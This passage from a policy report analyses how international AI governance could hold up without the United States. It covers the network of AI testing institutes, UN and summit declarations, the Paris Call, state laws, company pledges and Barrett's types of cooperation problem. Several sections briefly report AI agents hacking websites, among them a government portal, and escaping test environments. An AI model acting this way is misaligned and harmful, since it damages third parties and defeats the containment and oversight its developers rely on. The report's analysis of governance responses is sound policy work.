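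President Biden's administration helped build several of these arrangements. President Trump's second administration has refused most of the later ones but has stayed in the most active technical body.

| Initiative | What the United States did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Drafted it and won consensus | Built |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Signed it but has not ratified it | Unfinished |
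| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founded it and first chaired it | Built, still inside |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Did not sign | Refused |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against appointing its members | Refused |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Inside |
| Incident channel with China, September 2026 | Agreed to set it up | Built |
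| Paris Call, November 2026 | Joined the discussion but did not sign | Refused |

The Council of Europe convention, the only treaty in the table, requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the United States has not ratified it by September 2028, that would count as an American exit under the four-year rule in Heinkelmann-Wild's ExitUS dataset.

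### The network of AI institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI models, and other countries soon set up their own. A year later the American institute became the first chair of a network linking ten of these bodies, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

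NIST, the American standards agency that houses the institute, announced the network's founding in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. One stated aim was to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", so the Biden administration presented the network partly as a way to protect American companies from conflicting foreign rules.

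The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on a large language model from Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up instead of relying on a given text. Small differences in method could change the results, which is a problem if governments want to rely on one another's tests.

Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated images, text and sound, with private donors promising more than the American government. USAID, which has since closed, was to provide about a third of the total, and its share also covered broader AI work in poorer countries.

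In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network dropped "safety" from its name in December, at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The move away from "safety" was not purely American, since Britain had already replaced the word with "security" in its own institute's name.

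NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the administration's reasons for staying in the network. CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it intends to keep arguing for American interests there.

The network has become more productive since the change. In February 2026 it published its points of agreement on evaluations, the tests that measure what AI models can do. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute AISI, the network agrees that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also check performance in different languages, because a model's safeguards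 may work in one language and fail in another.

In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first full guide, which is for independent evaluators. It explains how to choose tests, keep results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, so that a weak result does not just reflect poor instructions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide builds most notably on a NIST publication. American methods therefore still shape the network's main product, even though the United States has given up the chair.

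Individual members have also published papers on questions that the February list left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model. Canada's institute wrote about which details evaluators should keep secret, such as test questions about biological weapons, and France's wrote about how to set priorities when time and computing power are short. The July announcement mentions no paper on whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm. That question is closest to the network's original purpose, since its members agreed in 2024 to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

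All ten members have stayed, and the next guidance will cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But the network only gives advice, and cannot block a release or require a company to submit a model for testing. Because the United States never left, the network's record also doesn't show how it would manage without American membership.

### At the summits and the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The resolution was not binding, but it encouraged governments to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to help poorer countries benefit from the technology.

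The American position changed in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He called the United States the leader in AI and said the administration planned "to keep it that way". About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

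The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that was sceptical of the early alarm about AI, saw Vance's speech as the public end of a collective effort that began in 2023. It also found signs of the change before Trump's election, as governments came to regard AI as a strategic technology they had to control for their own benefit. Britain's refusal to sign supports that view.

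In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The United States openly opposed the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to two. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Their objection was to the UN having any role at all, since the panel can only assess research and its creation placed no obligation on American companies.

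The United States, China and more than 80 other countries signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi later that month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration consisted of voluntary aims, many of them about spreading access to AI.

### The Paris Call

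President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video. The resulting text, which appears in full in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments:

- **Testing:** the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and publish the findings that are not sensitive.
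- **Responsibility:** developers will disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down their models, including during training.
- **Warnings:** governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will protect whistleblowers.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French developer. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine countries and nine companies.

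Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is weak and sets no shared limits on risk. The wording supports the criticism. For example, the signatories promise only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incident reporting would help.

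Even so, the text is more demanding than the New Delhi declaration. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm. Both points would be awkward for an administration that opposes strict regulation at home, which may explain why the United States did not sign.

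However, a missing signature does not always mean opposition. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries called in September for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, and France did not sign. But France hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later.

The Paris Call also gives the network of AI institutes a role in making test results comparable between countries. As a member of that network, the United States can influence how the signatories test American models without accepting any of the other commitments.

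### Why Washington refuses

Ten days after the Paris meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and promised not to let anyone stifle the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

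Reports differ on the exact wording. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, also has "robust", but Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "globalist regulation". "Robust" would cover strict American laws as well as international ones, while "globalist" is aimed at international rules. The practical difference may be small, because Trump goes on to reject "anything to control and stifle" AI in the same sentence. He announced no new order or bill in the speech, and remarks at this forum do not bind any government.

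Trump usually argues that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that many of the largest AI companies are American, so Washington has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. At present, it prefers to regulate them very little. China also has a reason to avoid an enforceable agreement, because inspectors would need access to confidential models and training methods.

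This explains the lack of binding rules better than it explains the vote against a scientific panel with no power over companies. General hostility to the UN is a more likely reason for that vote. Heinkelmann-Wild's theory about control also fits, since the United States stays in a small technical network that borrows American methods but votes against a UN body that the majority can create without it.

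### The agreements Washington prefers

The United States negotiates about AI, usually with one government or a small group. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents. In September, Bessent called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The two countries proposed a system that would let each warn the other about incidents that threaten national security.

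Within a week the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel could be valuable in an emergency, but it would only carry warnings and would not limit what either country's companies build.

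Other agreements are meant to keep technology away from China. Pax Silica, an American-led group that India joined during the New Delhi summit, works to secure supplies of chips and the materials for them. Chatham House describes it as based on economic capabilities and shared interests, unlike earlier alliances that appealed to democratic values. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

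The administration is also willing to regulate AI abroad through American law. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. Data centre operators there will need an American licence. Washington can impose such conditions without other countries' approval because it controls the chips.

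### How other governments have responded

The European Union has gone furthest, because its AI Act does not need American consent and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments.

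Chatham House doubts that Europe can set rules for the world. It points out that few governments have copied the AI Act, that France and Germany lobbied to weaken its requirements, and that fear of an American backlash has made Brussels more cautious. The Union also set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the law, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend. The investigations would be a serious test of whether the Union will use its powers against American companies.

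The UN has continued its work on AI governance since the United States voted against its panel. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States could block a joint text or insist on a weaker one. But when the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, most of the other members adopted a declaration without it.

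Chatham House thinks governments may build a lasting system only after a crisis makes doing nothing more politically damaging than cooperating. Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for this view. The channel with China, the Paris Call and Burnham's proposal all came after the summer's hacking incidents, though none has yet produced a binding international rule.

### State laws and the effort to override them

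American states have passed the kind of AI law that the federal government has avoided. California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York followed in December with a similar law that requires reports within 72 hours.

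California's law matters well beyond the state because several leading companies are headquartered there. It requires the largest developers to explain how they take international standards into account. A guide from the network of institutes could therefore influence what companies publish in California, even though the network cannot impose requirements.

The Trump administration argues that differing state laws burden the AI industry and weaken it against China. Its allies in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws through a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered onerous.

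An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs Congress to override the law or a court to strike it down, and its case in court is stronger if Congress has passed a conflicting federal law. State AI laws are therefore harder to remove than California's vehicle standards, which depended on federal permission.

### What the companies signed

American AI companies have accepted more international commitments than their government has. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act.

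| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Did not sign |

A company that signs the European code gets a simpler way to comply with a law that applies to it anyway. Meta did not sign but still has to obey that law. Signing the Paris Call brings no such benefit, so it may be better evidence of what a company is willing to promise, though breaking the promise carries no penalty.

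Google is absent from the Paris Call but does not necessarily object to outside testing. In September 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, publicly supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

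## Which lessons from earlier exits carry over to AI?

The damage from an American exit depends partly on the kind of problem the remaining members are trying to solve. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, other countries' emission cuts still counted. When League of Nations members considered cutting off Italy's oil, American companies could have undone the embargo by selling Italy more. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts international problems along these lines. AI governance involves several of these types, so a lesson that holds for testing standards may not hold for limits on dangerous research.

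### Three kinds of problem

In a summation problem, which Barrett calls "aggregate effort", every participant's contribution adds to the total. Climate change is the usual example. In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant sets the outcome for everyone. *Book Review* (2009), Anomaly's assessment of Barrett's book, points out that a single country where polio still spreads can prevent the world from eradicating it, whereas Monaco's emissions are too small to matter to the climate. In a coordination problem, participants gain by all doing the same thing, as with standards for oil tankers.

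A hypothetical example with four countries, one twice as large as each of the others, shows how differently the three respond to an exit.

Suppose a large country can cut emissions by four units and three smaller countries can cut them by two units each. Each unit costs $2.5 billion and brings every smaller country $1 billion in benefits, wherever the cut happens. If all four take part, a smaller country pays $5 billion and receives $10 billion. Without the large country, it still pays $5 billion but receives only $6 billion. The agreement is still worth having, although each remaining member would do better by dropping out while the others kept paying. If a unit cost $4 billion, a smaller country would pay $8 billion for $6 billion in benefits, and the agreement would probably collapse. When a large member leaves, the regime can therefore lose more than that member's share of the work.

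In a weakest-link problem, the world is only as safe as its least safe country. Suppose four countries, one large and three smaller, each start with a safety score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the smaller countries raise their scores to 8 and the large one stays at 3, the world also stays at 3, and the money the others spent has made it no safer. The result would be the same if one of the smaller countries had stayed out instead.

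As an example of a coordination problem, suppose one large country and three smaller ones are considering a common product test that costs each country $1.5 billion to adopt. A smaller country saves $1 billion for each other small country that accepts its results, and $2 billion if the large one does. If only the large country stays out, each smaller country still saves $2 billion, so none of them can gain by leaving. But if a second country also stays out, the remaining two save only $1 billion each, which is less than they pay.

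| Invented example | All four take part | Large country absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summation: total emission cuts | 10 units | 6 units |
| Net gain to each smaller country if a unit costs $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Net gain to each smaller country if a unit costs $4 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Weakest link: the world's safety score | 8 | 3 |
| Coordination: net gain to each smaller country | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

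Barrett's own classification, which AI Impacts (2016) reprints, draws similar conclusions about enforcement. Summation problems need treaties, and those treaties are hard to enforce. Coordination problems need little enforcement, and non-binding resolutions are often enough, but participation has to pass a threshold. Barrett's earlier paper *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a formal model to find that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation by themselves depends on the problem. In some cases even three countries cannot sustain it, while in others 200 can.

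### Where AI tasks fit

Agreeing on how to test AI models looks mainly like a coordination problem. Companies would rather run one set of tests that every government accepts than a different set for each, and governments want to compare results. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies developing safety standards as an aggregate effort, because it needs broad participation. It also warns of "regulatory flight", developers moving to places with lighter rules.

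The two views seem to describe different stages. A shared method of measurement imposes little burden and helps whoever uses it. Requiring models to pass the test before release is much more burdensome, and a country can attract companies by not requiring it. The network of AI institutes has attempted only the first stage, which may help explain why the Trump administration stayed in the network.

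Incident reporting is closer to a summation problem, since each report adds to what everyone knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, argues that even competitors benefit from sharing some safety information. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on aviation safety. But reports are not interchangeable the way tonnes of carbon dioxide are. If an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and the incident goes unreported, more reports from France cannot make up for it. A system without the United States would still be useful, but it would miss many of the incidents its members most need to hear about.

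Limits on dangerous development fall under another of Barrett's categories, "mutual restraint", in which countries must refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. They resemble a weakest-link problem, because a single developer that goes ahead can cause the harm. AI Impacts applied the category to the danger that a government might use a superintelligent AI for its own benefit. Other governments would fear this and might start a race that put speed before safety. The article's most hopeful precedent is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 largely because governments understood how terrible a nuclear war would be. The article suggests that a similar taboo might develop around AI if all the leading powers took the danger as seriously.

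Safety research is the easiest of these tasks to do without the United States. Barrett calls such problems "single best effort", because one success can serve everyone. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended. They also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes models safer can also make them more powerful, so a government may keep the results from its rivals.

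### How indispensable is the United States?

The United States causes much of the problem in AI and owns much of what a solution would need, which is enough to make it indispensable in Heinkelmann-Wild's sense. Its threats over the shipping rule show that it could also undermine a regime from outside.

Training and running the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. By comparison, the United States produced 14% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

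China's share is smaller still when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may supply about a third of China's total. Chinese manufacturers cannot quickly close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

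Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares downloadable models with the best ones that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026 the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out a month before, and it will keep growing until a better downloadable model appears. On a different index, Epoch AI finds that downloadable models from all countries have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer.

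Reports differ on where the gap between American and Chinese AI models is heading. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that China was closing it. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it could widen to nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

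Computing power matters most if governments want to monitor AI through chips and data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules based on computing power and an international agency to monitor them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. If the United States stayed out, such an agency could reach only about 28% of the computing power installed since 2022.

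Because the gap between American and Chinese models is short, American participation alone would not be enough. If American companies accepted a limit and Chinese companies did not, the limit might delay the most dangerous systems by only a few months. This suggests that limits on dangerous development need both countries, although the measurements of the gap do not show this directly.

### Who could lead instead?

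When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the European Union and China both had large emissions to cut and enough diplomatic influence to keep other countries in. The powers that could hold an AI agreement together after an American exit are weaker. Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in traditional supercomputing, as marginal in AI computing clusters. The European Union has a large market and an AI law but depends on American companies for most of the leading models.

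If Heinkelmann-Wild's test of independence from American trade also covered AI chips, few countries besides China would pass. The United States also depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost all the leading AI chips. This gives Taiwan leverage in theory, but Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it is unlikely to lead a regime that Washington opposes.

China may want to lead on AI governance, but on its own terms. According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, China has avoided Western-led agreements such as the Council of Europe's AI convention and promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese leadership might also bring the United States back. During Trump's first term, the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, possibly to counter Chinese influence. But if the United States returned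 in order to compete with China, agreement could be harder to reach.

The Paris Call, the UN panel and the network of institutes would themselves offer little protection if the United States left, because all three would score close to zero on Heinkelmann-Wild's index of authority. In his statistical model, a regime with ten powerful members, no such authority and an indispensable United States has about a 15% chance of holding steady. That estimate does not transfer directly to AI, because his cases do not include a technology that changes this fast. Weak institutions can also survive easily because they require so little of their members, so a network that publishes advice could last for decades after an American exit without making AI any safer.

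### Agreements that avoid the Senate

In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) concludes from Kyoto that AI negotiators should not overestimate what American politicians will ratify. Like the Paris Agreement, an AI agreement could rely on duties that a president can accept without a Senate vote, such as sharing test methods and reporting incidents.

A president can also withdraw from such an agreement unilaterally. The Paris Agreement has kept its other members through two American exits, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes too far in arguing that long-term cooperation becomes "nearly impossible" when one administration negotiates safety standards and the next abandons them. But countries can more easily resume reporting after a four-year gap than undo the results of four years of dangerous AI development.

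If governments kept binding limits out of an AI agreement, as they did in the Paris climate agreement, they could still agree on standards and reporting, but limits on dangerous development would become voluntary. An act of Congress that sets conditions for leaving, as the one on the WHO did, may be a better route to those limits than a treaty or a presidential signature. Passing one would be difficult in a Congress as divided as the current one, but less difficult than winning the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs.

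### Entry rules that no single state can block

The Kyoto Protocol's entry into force depended on the ratifying countries' share of emissions, so Russia could block it once the United States had refused to ratify. If an AI treaty similarly needed ratification by countries with 55% of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block it alone, because all other countries together have only about 28%. A treaty that took effect after a set number of countries had ratified it, say 20, would avoid this problem.

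But Kyoto's threshold also assured governments that they would not have to make costly emissions cuts while their main competitors did nothing. A treaty that takes effect once any 20 countries join might bind only countries that develop no advanced AI. If a few countries that do develop it also joined, companies could move elsewhere.

It may be best to use different rules for different tasks. Testing standards and incident reporting could begin with a small group, since its members would benefit from the start. Expensive limits could take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified them. That would give each country a veto, but a limit that either one ignored would achieve little anyway. None of the works that compare AI with climate treaties proposes this arrangement, though it follows fairly directly from Barrett's categories.

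### Spreading the money early

UNESCO was better prepared for its latest American exit because it had found other donors in advance, whereas the WHO had to cut more than a fifth of its staff. An AI institution could reduce the risk of such cuts by limiting how much of its budget comes from any one member.

The usual objection is that nobody else wants to pay. Blomquist and colleagues explain that a country or company bears the full cost of its safety work while everyone shares the benefits, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In AI, the natural private donors would be technology companies, which have an interest in how the institution judges their products. A major donor's influence can extend to the choice of director, as the Rockefeller Foundation's did in the League's network of scholars.

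For an AI institution, however, losing American expertise and access to models would probably do more harm than losing American money. The network of institutes is cheap to run, and its other members could replace an American contribution. They would have more trouble replacing American testing methods, staff who understand the newest models, and access to the models themselves. To prepare for an exit, other governments would have to train their own evaluators and buy enough computing power to run demanding tests without American help. Access would be the hardest to replace, because a company can refuse to show an unreleased model to even a well-funded foreign institute.

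### Binding companies through their markets

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Anomaly explains that once enough countries had signed, Montreal imposed trade sanctions on those that did not comply. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy, a club whose members would give one another trade benefits unavailable to outsiders.

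The European Union's AI Act uses market access in a similar way. The industry's concentration makes this easier, because there are few companies to regulate. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

AI rules may cost more to follow than the Montreal Protocol did. Anomaly points out that companies could replace ozone-damaging chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive. A trade penalty works best when complying costs less than losing the market. Most AI companies could afford to publish test results, but they might give up a foreign market before they gave up their most powerful model.

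Market rules are also hard to apply to dangers that arise before a product is sold. A company can train a model in Texas and use it for its own research for months without offering it to European customers. It is also hard to keep out a model like Kimi once anyone can download it. Washington could also retaliate, as it threatened to do over shipping. Using market rules is still the most promising of the four lessons while the United States refuses to join, because it does not require American consent, though it works better for regulating products than for limiting research.

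### Where the comparison with climate fails

Perlo, who wants governments to learn from the climate conferences, names several differences between climate and AI. Countries such as India, Russia and Brazil produce enough emissions to matter in any climate agreement, but they are unlikely to matter as much in AI. The United States and China also see AI as a matter of national security. In the climate talks, they argued for years about whether China should still count as a developing country, but neither feared that the other would gain a military advantage by cutting emissions.

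AI also develops faster than governments have negotiated climate agreements. It took them 21 yearly conferences to adopt the Paris Agreement, and the Kyoto Protocol entered into force more than seven years after its adoption. The best American AI models, by comparison, lead the best Chinese ones by a few months. An American absence from an AI agreement as long as the current one from the Paris Agreement would span many generations of models. Perlo therefore wants governments to draft agreements now, so that they could adopt them quickly when the danger becomes clearer.

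Outsiders also have less information about AI than about emissions. Researchers could estimate much of the missing data on American emissions, but they have no similar way to learn what an unreleased AI model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that checking compliance will probably require international cooperation because the AI hardware supply chain crosses many borders. Without American help, the other members might be able to track where chips went but not how companies used them.

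Harvard International Review reports that most experts who compare climate and AI governance prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to a treaty. Encouragingly, dozens of American scientists have continued to write the IPCC's reports after the American withdrawal. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere from anywhere, while a panel on AI would need information that a few companies control.

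Blomquist and colleagues warn that describing AI safety as everyone's problem could distract from the responsibility of the few companies and governments that build the most advanced systems. Climate diplomacy partly dealt with the same difficulty by expecting more from rich countries. In AI, the list of those most responsible would be far shorter, with the United States at the top.

### Would rules without the United States reduce the risk?

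Some critics would reject all four lessons because, in their view, rules without the United States would slow down the countries that accept them and leave the danger in place. Harvard International Review says the biggest contributors to AI risk might stay out of a treaty, as the United States did with Kyoto. The Associated Press describes the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them.

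A simple calculation supports the critics on limits to dangerous development. Suppose the world has ten advanced AI projects, seven of them American, which roughly matches the American share of computing power. Suppose also that each project independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that strict rules would reduce this to 0.2%. These risk figures are invented.

| Who follows the rules | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
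|---|---:|
| Nobody | 18% |
| The three projects outside the United States | 14% |
| All ten | 2% |

Rules that the United States doesn't join still remove about a quarter of the risk, compared with almost nine-tenths if everyone takes part. In a pure weakest-link model, partial participation would achieve nothing. But if the three regulated projects moved to the United States to escape the rules, the risk would return to 18%.

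The objection is much weaker for other tasks. A shared testing method does not slow its users down much, and a warning about a dangerous incident is useful even to a country whose rivals send none. Rules can also start in a few places and spread. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear safety developed mainly through national regulation, and that American reforms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island later contributed to international standards. The AI laws in California and the European Union, which already apply to American companies, could have a similar effect.

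The Internet Governance Project objects on different grounds. It regards the 2023 alarm about AI as a panic and doubts that AI needed collective rules at all. In February 2025 it also wrote that the American retreat was starting a trend towards defections. The hacking incidents of 2026 make the danger of AI harder to dismiss, and the trend has been limited so far. Britain, for example, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration but later signed the Paris Call.
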